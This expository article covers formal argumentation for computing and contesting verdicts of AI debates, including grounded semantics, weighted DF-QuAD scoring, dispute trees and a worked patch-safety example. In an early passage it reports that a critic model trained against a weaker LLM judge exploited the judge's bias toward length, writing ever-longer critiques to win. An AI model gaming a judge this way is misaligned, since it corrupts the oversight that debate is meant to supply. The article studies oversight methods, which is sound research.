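# Explaining and contesting debate verdicts computed by formal argumentation

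## How a debate becomes an argument graph and a verdict

Formal argumentation is a field of logic and artificial intelligence that studies how to settle a dispute from its structure. Researchers represent a dispute as a set of arguments, record which arguments attack which, and apply a fixed rule to decide which to accept. In recent years they have applied this method to text produced by large language models (LLMs), including debates in which several models generate arguments for and against one claim. The arguments and attacks form a graph that anyone can inspect, and the rule uses this graph to compute a verdict on the claim. A person who must act on the verdict can therefore ask how it was reached and challenge the parts that look wrong.

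### What AI debate is for, and why compute its outcome

Debate between AI systems began as a method of supervision proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. A judge who can't answer the question alone may still be able to tell whose case survives the other side's criticism. Theoretical papers such as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) design protocols for this, which are rules for the debaters and for how the judge should evaluate what they say.

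There is modest evidence that debate helps a judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had one strong model argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges picked the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing a single adviser argue for one answer gave no such gain. The low starting figure is expected because, by design, about half the judges began with a false belief, but 57.6% is still low for a choice between two statements. Results were mixed when weaker LLMs were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that chance could explain (p = .068).

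Debaters can also exploit a judge's biases. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them before a weaker LLM judge. The judge's decisions stayed in line with the truth for much longer when training included the critic. In preliminary runs with no word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer to keep the game balanced.

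One response is to replace the judge's final decision with a formal calculation. *ARGORA* (2026) contrasts the usual arrangement, in which a judge model or a simple vote closes the debate, with systems that build an explicit argument graph and evaluate it by a formal semantics. A semantics is a rule that computes from the graph which arguments stand, or how strong each one is. Eloquence and length do not affect the result. LLMs do not reliably reproduce the results of a semantics when they read the same debate as plain text. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four models debates with the attack and support links removed, asked them to rank the arguments, and compared the rankings with those of a formal semantics. With a plain instruction, the average rank correlation was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised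 it to 0.46 on short debates and 0.35 on the longer scenes from *Twelve Angry Men*. The models were GPT-4o and its contemporaries, so current ones may well do better. Disagreement with the semantics is also an error only if the semantics is the right standard. The researchers defend that choice by citing earlier evidence that its principles match human judgments of argument strength.

Greater accuracy is not a good reason to adopt a semantics. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compared several argumentation-based methods with direct LLM judgment on six collections of human debates and discussions. An existing method that has an LLM invent arguments for and against a claim, and then scores them, reached about 65% accuracy, against 74.4% for an LLM asked directly. The paper's own method, which builds arguments from each speaker's point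 of view, reached 78.4%. However, it takes the claim's starting score from a separate decision model that reached 77.0% alone, so the graph itself seems to add little. Accuracy here mostly meant predicting who won or whose side the audience moved towards, not whether the claim was true. The better reason to use a computed verdict is that, given the graph, the same inputs always produce the same verdict through steps a reviewer can check.

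Han and colleagues divide the work of such systems into four stages, which helps locate faults. First, the system constructs the arguments and their relations, usually with an LLM. Second, it assesses them, for instance by giving each one a score. Third, the semantics computes a result, and fourth, a decision rule turns that result into an answer. Only the computation is guaranteed to be free of judgment. If the LLM misreads the debate while building the graph, the semantics will still be computed correctly, but on the wrong graph.

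### Arguments, attacks and defence

The definitions come from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). An argument graph is a set of arguments together with an attack relation, which lists the ordered pairs in which the first argument attacks the second. The literature calls it an abstract argumentation framework because it leaves out what each argument is made of and records only which arguments attack which.

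Four definitions follow, each building on the one before it.

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself.
- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. An argument with no attackers needs no defence, so every set defends it, including the empty one.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. It is a position that someone could hold against every objection in the graph without contradicting themselves.
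- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible, in the sense that no bigger admissible set contains it.

The grounded extension is more cautious. It is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. In a finite graph, one can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first application yields the arguments that nothing attacks. Each later application adds the arguments that the current set defends, and the process stops when an application adds nothing.

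Dung illustrates this with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that negotiation is impossible because the other government does not recognise his. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which justifies his own side's refusal and so attacks the reply. Nothing attacks this argument, so it enters the grounded extension in the first round. It defeats the reply and so defends the opening argument, which enters in the second round, in line with the proverb Dung wanted to formalise, that whoever has the last word laughs best.

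If the speakers had stopped after the reply, neither argument would have been in the grounded extension, because each could be accepted only after the other had been defeated. Dung's standard example of this is the Nixon diamond, in which one argument concludes that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. The grounded extension is empty, and there are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments.

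*An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011) labels each argument "in", "out" or "undec", here called accepted, rejected and undecided. An argument is accepted if all its attackers are rejected or it has none, and rejected if at least one attacker is accepted. Any other argument is undecided. Some graphs have several labellings that meet these conditions, and the grounded semantics selects the one that accepts the fewest arguments. One can find this labelling by hand by accepting the unattacked arguments, rejecting everything they attack, removing both groups from the graph, and repeating these steps on the rest. Once no unattacked arguments remain, any arguments still in the graph are undecided.

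The choice between grounded and preferred semantics can change a verdict. Baroni and colleagues give a graph in which A and B attack each other, both attack C, and C attacks D. Every argument is attacked, so under the grounded semantics all four are undecided. There are two preferred extensions, {A, D} and {B, D}, and both contain D, because accepting either A or B defeats C, the only attacker of D. A reviewer may find it perverse to leave D undecided, but many people would accept occasional caution of this kind for a claim like "this is safe". The grounded semantics also always gives exactly one answer and is quick to compute, whereas finding preferred extensions can take exponential time in the worst case.

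### The patch debate

In an invented example, AI systems debate the claim that a team's software patch is safe to deploy. The debate produces eight arguments and seven attacks.

| | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a | The patch is safe to deploy | (the claim) |
| b | It writes to memory that another thread reads | a |
| c | A lock guards that memory | b |
| d | The lock is released too early | c |
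| e | The log behind d is from an old version | d |
| h | The other thread was removed | b |
| f | It was never tested under load | a |
| g | A load test ran last night | f |

A thread is a part of a program that runs alongside other parts. If one thread reads memory while another is writing to it, the first may get half-finished data. A lock prevents this by making the threads take turns. So b is a serious objection, and the debaters answer it in two separate ways: the lock makes the sharing safe (c), or there is no longer anything to share with (h).

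Nothing attacks e, g or h, so the first round accepts these three and rejects the arguments they attack. Those are d, attacked by e; f, attacked by g; and b, attacked by h. The second round accepts the arguments whose attackers have all been rejected. These are c, whose only attacker was d, and the claim a, whose attackers were b and f. A third round adds nothing. The grounded extension is {a, c, e, g, h}, the rejected arguments are b, d and f, and no argument is undecided. The verdict is that the patch is safe to deploy.

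Argument a does not depend on c, because h rules out b in the first round. Without h, e would defend c against d, c would enter in the second round and rule out b, and a would enter in the third. The verdict would be the same, but it would depend on the lock. An explanation that mentions only the lock, or only the removed thread, therefore omits one of two routes to the same result.

In this graph, the set {c} is not admissible, because d attacks c and nothing in the set attacks d. Adding e, which attacks d, makes the set admissible. An argument that defends a claim may therefore need its own defence, sometimes from an argument several attacks away from the claim.

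Grounded and preferred semantics give the same verdict in the patch debate. Dung proves that a graph with no endless chain of attacks has exactly one preferred extension, which is also the grounded extension. A chain traced backwards from argument a stops at e, g or h after at most four attacks. The proof covers any finite debate without loops, such as one where each new argument only answers earlier ones. Arguments that attack each other form a loop, as in the Nixon diamond.

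The number and length of arguments do not in themselves affect the verdict. Ten more objections to a would leave it unchanged if an accepted argument attacked each of them, but a single unanswered objection would overturn it. The computation also does not check whether an argument is true, for example whether a load test really ran last night. An argument stands because no accepted argument attacks it, and in an AI debate that may be because it is true or because no debater thought to question it.

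### When arguments have strengths

Labelling arguments as accepted or rejected is too coarse when they are merely plausible. A weighted argument graph, called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), adds a support relation to the attack relation and gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, set before any replies to it are considered. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026), an LLM mines the arguments from written guidelines and estimates their base scores. A gradual semantics then computes each argument's strength from its base score and the effects of its attackers and supporters.

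A common choice is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate, which Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016. It works in two steps. The first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of all attackers of an argument into one attacking force, and does the same separately for its supporters:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) ⋯ (1 − vₙ), with F = 0 if there are none.

Each additional attacker increases the force, but by less and less, and the total never exceeds 1. The second step moves the base score τ according to which force is greater. With attacking force v⁻ and supporting force v⁺, the strength σ is:

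- σ = τ, if v⁻ = v⁺
- σ = τ × (1 − (v⁻ − v⁺)), if v⁻ > v⁺
- σ = τ + (1 − τ) × (v⁺ − v⁻), if v⁺ > v⁻

Excess attack removes a share of the argument's score, and excess support closes a share of the gap between that score and 1. In a graph without loops, the calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, whose strengths equal their base scores, and works towards the claim. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) notes that a fixed graph with fixed base scores always yields the same strengths.

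For example, the claim that a town library should open on Sundays might have a base score of 0.5 and pass if its strength is at least 0.5, the threshold that Han and colleagues use. One argument attacks the claim because staff costs would rise (base score 0.8), and another supports it because many visitors have asked for Sunday hours (0.6). The attack exceeds the support by 0.2, so the claim's strength is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, and it fails. Someone then attacks the costs argument by pointing out that volunteers have offered to cover the shift (0.5). This lowers the strength of the costs argument to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Support now exceeds attack by 0.2, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and passes. Someone else then attacks the claim on the grounds that the building is expensive to heat (0.5). The combined strength of the two attacks is 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7, which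 exceeds the support by 0.1, so the claim drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45 and fails again.

The volunteers argument halved the strength of the costs argument, whereas under the grounded semantics it would have removed it. Halving is closer to how people treat imperfect rebuttals, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on numbers that usually come from an LLM. If the heating argument had started at 0.3, for example, the claim would have ended at 0.51 and passed. Some systems also give each attack or support an edge weight from 0 to 1, which scales how much of the attacking or supporting argument's strength passes along it. This separates whether heating is expensive from how much that matters for Sunday opening, but it adds another number to get right.

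### A system in which the attack graph decides

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Rashomon Memory*, built a working example that uses Dung's semantics without weights. The paper is about the memory of an AI agent that serves several goals at once. Three LLM instances, called perspectives (Relationship Strategy, Risk Management and Financial Planning), keep separate records of one company's dealings with a client. The first records a 15% discount as a signal about trust, the second as a pricing precedent, and the third as lost margin. When a user asks a question, each perspective proposes an interpretation. Each may then attack the others' proposals as misleading for that question, giving a written reason. A program computes the grounded extension of the resulting graph without evaluating the reasons.

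The prototype used Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight recorded events and four questions. The same three perspectives produced a different graph each time.

| Question | Attacks | Accepted | Not accepted | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend similar terms to the client's subsidiary? | 2 | Risk, Financial | Relationship (rejected) | The two survivors combined |
| Was the discount a good decision? | 0 | All three | None | All three combined |
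| What is our current risk exposure? | 3 | Risk | Relationship, Financial (both rejected) | Risk Management's answer alone |
| How should we prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | None | All three (undecided) | Three conflicting framings side by side |

On risk exposure, Risk Management attacked the other two on the grounds that trust levels and profit margins don't measure risk in the sense the question required. Financial Planning also attacked Relationship Strategy. Nothing attacked Risk Management, so it was accepted in the first round and the other two were rejected. The user gets Risk Management's answer and a short account of what was rejected and why, drawn from the reasons attached to the attacks.

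In the debate about the quarterly review, Relationship Strategy proposed repairing the partnership, Risk Management proposed dealing with breaches of discount policy, and Financial Planning proposed recovering margin. Each argument attacked the other two. Because every argument is attacked and none is defended by an unattacked one, the grounded extension is empty and all three proposals are undecided. Preferred semantics would give three extensions, each containing one proposal, with no basis for choosing among them. The system reports the disagreement and tells the user that it cannot recommend one framing without the team's current priority.

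I think that is the most useful of the four outputs, because a fluent summary by a single model could easily have hidden the conflict.

The zero-attack case deserves more suspicion. Trust, precedent and margin might be expected to conflict over whether the discount was a good decision, but no perspective attacked another, so the semantics accepted all three. The verdict would be the same whether there was no reasonable attack to make or the LLM failed to make one. Sadowski and Chudziak call the reliability of the generated attacks the central open problem. They claim only that the design is feasible. They ran no user study, did not compare the design with simpler methods, and concede that with three perspectives simple heuristics could have reached the same outcomes.

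### Three questions for a reviewer

Even with the argument graph and the verdict, someone who has to sign off on the patch may want to know several things that are easy to confuse.

Answering "Why this verdict?" means identifying the part of the graph that produced it. In the patch debate, an answer has to show what defeated each of the two objections to a, the shared memory and the missing load test. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021), a survey of explanations built from argument graphs, lists several forms such an answer can take, including trees of attack and reply, selected sets of arguments, sub-graphs and dialogues.

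The question "What would change it?" is about graphs that differ from the actual one. If g, the load test, were removed, no argument would attack f, so a would be rejected. Removing h would not change the verdict. A reviewer with an hour to spare should therefore use it to check the load test, but a correct explanation of why a was accepted might not make that clear.

When the reviewer asks "How do I object?", she needs a way to act on her objection. Suppose she knows that last night's test ran on a different build. She must be able to enter that as a new argument against g and have the verdict recomputed. Then f stands again, and the patch is no longer accepted as safe. She may also want the correction to apply to later decisions. Dejl and colleagues call a challenge local if it corrects a single case and global if it changes the shared arguments the system will use to judge later cases.

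## Dispute trees: acceptance explained as attack and reply

A dispute tree explains why a claim is accepted by presenting the debate as a contest between two players. The proponent puts forward the claim, the opponent makes every attack on it in the graph, and the proponent answers each attack, as well as any attack on those answers. Fan and Toni (2022) point out in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* that the players are roles rather than actual agents. In an AI debate, an argument's place in the tree depends on what it attacks, not on which debater produced it.

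### Building the tree

The construction comes from Dung, Kowalski and Toni (2005), in *Dialectic proof procedures for assumption-based, admissible argumentation*. For an argument graph, the rules are:

- The root is the claim, and the proponent plays it.
- Below each proponent node there is one opponent node for every argument in the graph that attacks it.
- Below each opponent node there is exactly one proponent node, holding an argument that attacks the opponent's.
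- The tree has no other nodes.

The tree includes every attack the opponent can make because a single unanswered objection is enough to defeat a claim, while the proponent needs only one good reply to each attack. A branch ends when the proponent plays an argument that nothing attacks. If the opponent plays such an argument, the proponent cannot meet the third rule and has to try a different reply higher up the tree. The proponent's arguments make up the tree's defence set.

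In the patch debate, the claim a has two attackers, b and f, so both appear below it. Only g attacks f. The proponent can answer b with either h or c, and each choice produces a tree.

| | Thread tree | Lock tree |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to b (another thread reads the memory) | h (that thread was removed) | c (a lock guards the memory) |
| Attack on this reply | None | d (the lock is released too early) |
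| Reply to d | Not needed | e (the log behind d is from an old version) |
| Reply to f (no test under load) | g (a load test ran last night) | g |
| Defence set | {a, g, h} | {a, c, e, g} |
| Nodes in the tree | 5 | 7 |

Each tree omits the other's route to the verdict by design. Dung and colleagues note that a dispute tree contains only one successful reply to each attack and does not show the search for it. A larger structure, which they call an and-or tree, would contain all the alternative replies, including those that fail.

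Suppose a reviewer who wants to object to the verdict receives the lock tree, checks e, and finds that the log is current. Then d defeats c, and the explanation fails. The verdict does not change, because h still defeats b. A dispute tree gives sufficient grounds for accepting the claim, but it doesn't show that any particular one is necessary.

### Admissible, grounded and ideal trees

A dispute tree is admissible if no argument appears on both sides. The main theorem is that the defence set of an admissible tree is an admissible set. Conversely, if a claim belongs to some admissible set, it has an admissible tree whose defence set lies inside that set.

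Dung and colleagues proved this for assumption-based argumentation, where each argument is a deduction from assumptions and every attack on an argument must target one of those assumptions. The defence set then consists of the assumptions behind the proponent's arguments, and a tree is admissible if the proponent never attacks an assumption she also relies on. Čyras, Fan and colleagues give the version used here, for argument graphs, in a handbook chapter on assumption-based argumentation.

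The first half of the theorem follows from the definition of an admissible set. The proponent's arguments defend one another, because the tree contains every attack on each of them and a reply to every attack. They are also conflict-free. If one of them, x, attacked another, y, the second rule would put x below y as an opponent node, so x would appear on both sides, which an admissible tree rules out.

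A tree is grounded if it is finite. The defence set of a finite tree lies inside the grounded extension, and every argument in the grounded extension has a finite tree. Reading a finite tree from the bottom shows why. Nothing attacks the arguments at the ends of its branches, so they enter the grounded extension in the first round. They defeat the opponent's arguments just above them, which lets in the proponent's arguments above those, and so on up to the claim. Both trees for the patch are finite, so both defence sets lie inside the grounded extension {a, c, e, g, h}.

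A finite dispute tree needs no separate check for admissibility, because no argument can appear on both sides of it. Suppose some argument x did. Where the opponent plays x, the proponent replies with some y that attacks x. Where the proponent plays x, the opponent must play every attacker of x, including y. So y also appears on both sides, one level further down in each place, and the same reasoning applies to y, which means the tree would never end.

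A loop in the graph can make a tree admissible but not grounded. In the patch debate, g attacks f but f does not attack g. However, "it was never tested under load" and "a load test ran last night" contradict each other, so a system building the graph could reasonably have recorded attacks in both directions. The opponent could then answer g by playing f again, and the proponent could only reply with g, so the branch would run a, f, g, f, g without end. The tree is still admissible because the two sides never play the same argument. With h as the reply to b, its defence set is {a, g, h} as before. But the endless branch means the tree is not grounded, and no other tree can be, since only g attacks f. The verdict under the grounded semantics therefore changes from accepted to undecided.

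Someone defending f could build the same kind of endless tree, playing f against every g. Dung and colleagues call admissibility semantics credulous because different agents can admissibly hold contrary beliefs. An admissible tree therefore shows that a claim is defensible, but its opposite may be equally defensible. If a reviewer is deciding on a deployment, the explanation should make clear whether the tree is finite.

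Čyras, Fan and colleagues also define a middle standard, calling a tree ideal if none of the opponent's arguments has an admissible tree of its own. One of their examples carries over to the patch debate. In this version, f and g still attack each other, but f rests on a release checklist. One report, x, dates the checklist to Monday, before the patch was finished. Another report, y, dates it to Friday and says it was for a different patch. Each report undermines f, and the two attack each other because they disagree about the day. Defending f against x would require y, and defending it against y would require x. Both reports would then be on both sides, so f has no admissible tree. The branch in which f and g alternate is still endless, and a is still undecided under the grounded semantics, but the tree for a is now ideal because the opponent could not defend f. Many reviewers would probably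 accept a, since f fails whichever report is right.

### What the guarantees cover

Dispute trees often come with three guarantees, according to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020). Existence means that there is a tree to give, correctness that the tree establishes the status of the claim, and relevance that every argument in the tree bears on that status.

The guarantees hold only when the kind of tree matches the semantics that produced the verdict. For a claim accepted under the grounded semantics, a finite tree exists and is correct. An endless admissible tree would show that the claim belongs to some admissible set, but it would not correctly explain the grounded verdict. A relevant argument may still be unnecessary. In the lock tree, c, d and e are all relevant to the patch, but the thread tree does without them. Guaranteeing that an explanation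 contains nothing superfluous requires a further search for the smallest one.

A claim that the semantics rejects has no finite tree, since every attempt ends with an opponent's argument that the proponent can't answer. For such claims, Fan and Toni relax the third rule so that an opponent node has at most one reply. They use maximal trees, in which an opponent's argument may go unanswered only if no argument in the graph attacks it. If the patch debate lacked g, the maximal tree that uses h would end with f unanswered, and the reviewer could see that a reply to f is missing.

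Some maximal trees make a claim look worse off than it is. Suppose that e and g were both missing. With c as the reply to b, the tree would leave d and f unanswered. With h as the reply, it would leave only f. Fan and Toni call a maximal tree best-effort if no other maximal tree leaves only some of the same attacks unanswered, so here only the tree with h qualifies. They reserve the term for claims that are not admissible. This restriction matters because an unanswered attack in one tree does not prove that the claim fails. If only e were missing, the lock version would still end with d unanswered, yet a would be accepted through h. For claims that succeed, they similarly define a least-assumption tree as an admissible tree for which no alternative rests its final arguments on only some of the same assumptions.

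Another criticism, made in *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025), is that trees of abstract arguments ignore the arguments' internal structure, and so are insufficient for understanding the steps of inference. The lock tree, for example, shows that e attacks d, but not how anyone concluded from the log that the lock is released too early, which is the step that e attacks.

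Dung and colleagues had already defined a more detailed version, the concrete dispute tree, in which each node holds one step of an unfinished deduction. A player can attack an assumption as soon as it appears. This saves work, because a single reply can defeat every argument that would have been built from that step. But a person or a model must first translate a debate from ordinary prose into formal rules and assumptions.

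### Why trees grow, and how dialogues present them

In the patch debate, every argument except the claim attacks exactly one other, so nothing appears twice in a dispute tree. In other graphs, an argument that attacks several others can appear more than once. Suppose the opponent objects that the server's clock was wrong, so its dates cannot be trusted, and the proponent replies that an engineer checked the clock yesterday. The objection attacks both e, which depends on the date of a log, and g, which depends on the date of a test. The graph gains one node for the objection and one for the reply. The lock tree gains two of each, growing from 7 nodes to 11, because the objection appears below e on one branch and below g on another.

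When this happens at several levels, the copies multiply. For example, a claim might have two attackers and a single argument that answers both. That argument might have two attackers of its own, again with one common answer, and so on for ten levels. The graph has 31 arguments. In the tree, each level has twice as many nodes as the one above, for a total of 4,093. Real debates are unlikely to be this regular, but the example shows that a small graph can have a long explanation. It also shows why displaying every possible tree would be a poor way to make up for what a single tree omits. Paulino-Passos and Toni, in *On Monotonicity of Dispute Trees as Explanations for Case-Based Reasoning* (2022), observe that such trees would overlap, whereas the full graph, although not a tree, repeats nothing.

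A dialogue game presents the content of a tree one move at a time. It follows one branch to its end, returns to the last point where the opponent has another attack, and continues from there. For the thread tree, the proponent begins by claiming that the patch is safe. The opponent objects that the patch writes to memory that another thread reads, and the proponent replies that the other thread is gone. The opponent has no answer, so she returns to the claim and objects that nobody tested the patch under load. The proponent cites last night's test. The opponent has no attacks left, so the proponent wins. Dung and colleagues credit Vreeswijk and Prakken with the first procedures of this kind for admissible sets in abstract argument graphs.

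The dialogue format is familiar and lets a reader consider one exchange at a time. However, it hides the overall structure of the dispute, since the reader of a long dialogue has to remember which earlier argument the opponent has returned to. User studies are needed to determine whether people find it easier than a diagram. In AI debate, a reviewer could also mistake the dialogue for a transcript. It is a reconstruction, and the debaters may have made the same points in a different order or for different purposes.

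Programs can use the same kind of game to search for a tree. Čyras, Fan and colleagues describe algorithms called dispute derivations, which record what the proponent has relied on and what she has already attacked. This record prevents repeated attacks and helps keep the defence free of conflict. How a program uses it depends on the semantics. In the endless exchange between f and g, a program looking for an admissible defence can stop when f returns, since g has already answered it. A program computing the grounded verdict must not count this as a win, or it would accept an undecided claim.

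According to Dung and Thang, in *A Unified Framework for Representation and Development of Dialectical Proof Procedures*, the completeness of a dispute depends on the proponent's moves and its soundness on the opponent's. If the game omits a reply that the proponent could make, it may miss a defence that exists. If it omits an attack that the opponent could make, it may present an indefensible claim as defended, which is the more dangerous mistake when the claim is about safety.

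In some systems the dialogue builds the graph as well as the tree. The handbook chapter describes dialogues in which two agents with different information take turns contributing rules, assumptions and contraries (statements that contradict an assumption). The claim succeeds if it is acceptable in the joint framework formed by their contributions. Two agents can thus establish a claim that neither could have established alone, but the explanation covers only what they chose to disclose.

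### Trees for weighted argument graphs

In a weighted argument graph, the opponent's arguments usually weaken the claim without defeating it, so requiring a reply to every attack no longer makes sense. *Dispute Trees as Explanations in Quantitative (Bipolar) Argumentation* (Čyras, Kampik and Weng, 2022) proposes a different kind of tree for graphs without loops. The tree explains why an argument's final strength is above or below its base score.

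The claim is again the root, and each node below it holds an argument that attacks or supports the one above. A contribution function measures numerically how much each argument raises or lowers the claim's strength. A node is labelled proponent if its argument's contribution is zero or more, and opponent if it is negative. Because the label does not depend on position in the tree, two proponent nodes can follow one another, and opponent nodes can go unanswered.

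These rules are so loose that a tree always exists, because the claim alone counts as one. A sufficient tree is more useful because it settles the direction of change from the claim's base score, whatever the rest of the debate contains. If the claim's strength in the full graph is at or above its base score, a tree is sufficient when the strength computed from its arguments alone is also at or above that score, and stays there no matter which further arguments from the graph one adds to the tree. The definition for a fall in strength is analogous.

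In the worked example, a claim has a base score of 0.5 and ends at 0.519. A strong argument attacks the claim, another supports it, and a third attacks the strong attacker. A weak argument also supports the claim, and a fifth argument attacks this weak supporter and supports the strong attacker. The example uses a semantics that adds up the strengths of supporters and subtracts those of attackers, rather than DF-QuAD.

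| Arguments included | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|
| Claim, strong attacker, supporter, the attacker's own attacker | 0.524 |
| The same, with the argument that helps the strong attacker | 0.5003 |
| Claim, strong attacker, supporter | 0.481 |
| The full graph | 0.519 |

The four arguments in the first row form a sufficient tree, which the researchers show is the smallest one. It only just qualifies, because one extra argument brings the claim to within 0.0003 of its base score. A sufficient tree does not show how close the result was.

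For a sufficient tree to exist, the semantics must make an argument's strength depend only on arguments that have a path of attacks and supports leading to it, a principle the researchers call directional connectedness. To ensure that the tree also contains an argument that makes a difference, the contribution function must assign some argument a nonzero contribution whenever the claim's strength differs from its base score, and must assign zero to any argument with no path to the claim.

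These conditions are mild, but the tree explains only why a claim's score moved away from its base score, while a reviewer usually wants to know why the claim passed or failed a threshold. The two questions coincide when the base score equals the threshold, as in the library example, where both were 0.5. If a claim fell from 0.8 to 0.6 with the same threshold, the tree would explain the fall but not why the claim still passed. The choice of contribution function can also change which arguments count as opponents, so people must agree on a function before they can agree on an explanation. Čyras, Kampik and Weng call the work a very preliminary step and report no user study, and their slides list graphs with loops and explanations of thresholds as future work.

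### Drawing conclusions about other cases

People usually apply an explanation to more than the case it was given for. Someone who learns that a patch passed because a thread was removed and a load test ran may expect the next patch with both features to pass too. Paulino-Passos and Toni studied when such an inference is safe, using a system that decides new cases by comparing them with past ones. Čyras and colleagues mention a method of this type that classifies the outcomes of legislation and bases its explanations on dispute trees.

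In such a system, the arguments are past cases with known outcomes and a default case. A past case attacks a less specific one that had the opposite outcome, unless another case with the attacker's outcome lies between them in specificity. The new case attacks every past case that is irrelevant to it. If the grounded extension contains the default case, the new case gets the default outcome. Otherwise, it gets the opposite outcome.

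Their example concerns credit. By default, the system refuses an applicant aged 30 with an income of £25,000. A past case counts as relevant to a new applicant if its age and its income both lie between the default values and the applicant's. For an applicant aged 90 with an income of £200,000, the explanation is a single chain of four cases, in which each attacks the one before:

| Past case (age, income) | Outcome | Label in the tree |
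|---|---|---|
| 30, £25,000 (the default) | Refused | Losing |
| 40, £30,000 | Granted | Winning |
| 60, £42,000 | Refused | Losing |
| 86, £150,000 | Granted | Winning |

The system grants the credit. The tree marks each case as winning or losing, so it can explain the default's rejection as well as its acceptance. The other rules are the same as before. Every attacker of a winning case appears, and each losing case has one winning reply.

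A reader can reuse the tree for another applicant by following each branch from the root to the last case relevant to that person. If this case is winning on every branch, the new applicant is certain to get the same outcome. For an applicant aged 50 with £50,000, the last relevant case is the 40-year-old's, which is winning, so the system must grant the credit. The 60-year-old's refusal would have been an objection, but it is irrelevant to someone aged 50, so the new case defeats it. This also produces a correct tree for the new applicant.

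If the last relevant case on any branch is losing, the tree doesn't determine the outcome. For an applicant aged 19 with £110,000, the only relevant case in the tree is the default, which is losing. The system would still grant the credit because of a past case outside the tree, in which the applicant was 20 and had £100,000. The tree doesn't distinguish this new applicant from one aged 21 with the same income, whom the system would refuse because that past case is irrelevant to them.

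Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that conclusions drawn by this test are faithful, consistent and monotonic. Faithful means that the system gives the predicted outcome. Consistent means that no collection of trees supports two different outcomes for the same case. Monotonic means that seeing more trees never forces the reader to withdraw an earlier conclusion.

They contrast this with counterfactual explanation, which gives a nearby case that would have had a different outcome. Suppose the explanation given to the 50-year-old with £50,000 is that an applicant aged 75 with £43,000 would have been refused. If readers take this to be the smallest change that matters, they will expect an applicant aged 65 with £45,000 to get credit. But under the system's own rules that applicant is refused, so readers have to retract the inference. The dispute tree for the 90-year-old avoids this mistake because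 its last case relevant to the 65-year-old is a losing one and so supports no conclusion.

The results are safe because they are conservative. One losing case in the wrong place makes the whole tree unusable for a new applicant. The researchers leave open how often trees can be reused in real applications and whether people find them useful as explanations. The proofs also require an argument graph without loops, which is guaranteed if no two past cases have identical features but different outcomes. Most importantly, the proofs assume that the reader applies the test, so they do not show that people who only look at a tree will generalise correctly from it.

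The patch debate has no ordering of cases by relevance, so these theorems do not apply to it. However, the construction rules do imply that if a later debate contains the same defence set and replies, and nothing new attacks any argument in that set, the old tree still works and the claim is accepted again. The reviewer has to check the new graph to confirm these conditions, because the old tree cannot show whether the next patch faces a new objection.

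## Attack paths and the smallest sets of arguments that explain acceptance

A dispute tree can have far more nodes than the debate has arguments. A shorter explanation of why a claim was accepted names a small set of arguments that secures it. For the patch, that might be "because the other thread was removed and a load test ran last night". Researchers have proposed several definitions of such a set. They differ in whether an explanation may cite an argument without showing how it survived a challenge, which is the difference that matters most to a reviewer.

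### Which arguments can affect the claim

Listing the whole grounded extension would explain the verdict on the patch badly, because the list can include arguments that have nothing to do with the claim. If a debater had added that the release notes are finished, nobody would have attacked this, and the grounded extension would have included it. Preferred extensions have the same problem, since they are as large as possible by definition. *Revisiting initial sets in abstract argumentation* (Thimm, 2022) gives an example of an argument that belongs to a preferred extension with five members but forms an admissible set with just one other argument.

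A first filter is the attack path, a chain of attacks that leads from an argument to the claim. The argument at the start is an attacker of the claim if the path's length is odd and a defender if it is even.

| Argument | Path to a | Length | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| b (another thread reads the memory) | b→a | 1 | Attacker |
| f (no test under load) | f→a | 1 | Attacker |
| c (a lock guards the memory) | c→b→a | 2 | Defender |
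| h (the other thread was removed) | h→b→a | 2 | Defender |
| g (a load test ran last night) | g→f→a | 2 | Defender |
| d (the lock is released too early) | d→c→b→a | 3 | Attacker |
| e (the log behind d is from an old version) | e→d→c→b→a | 4 | Defender |

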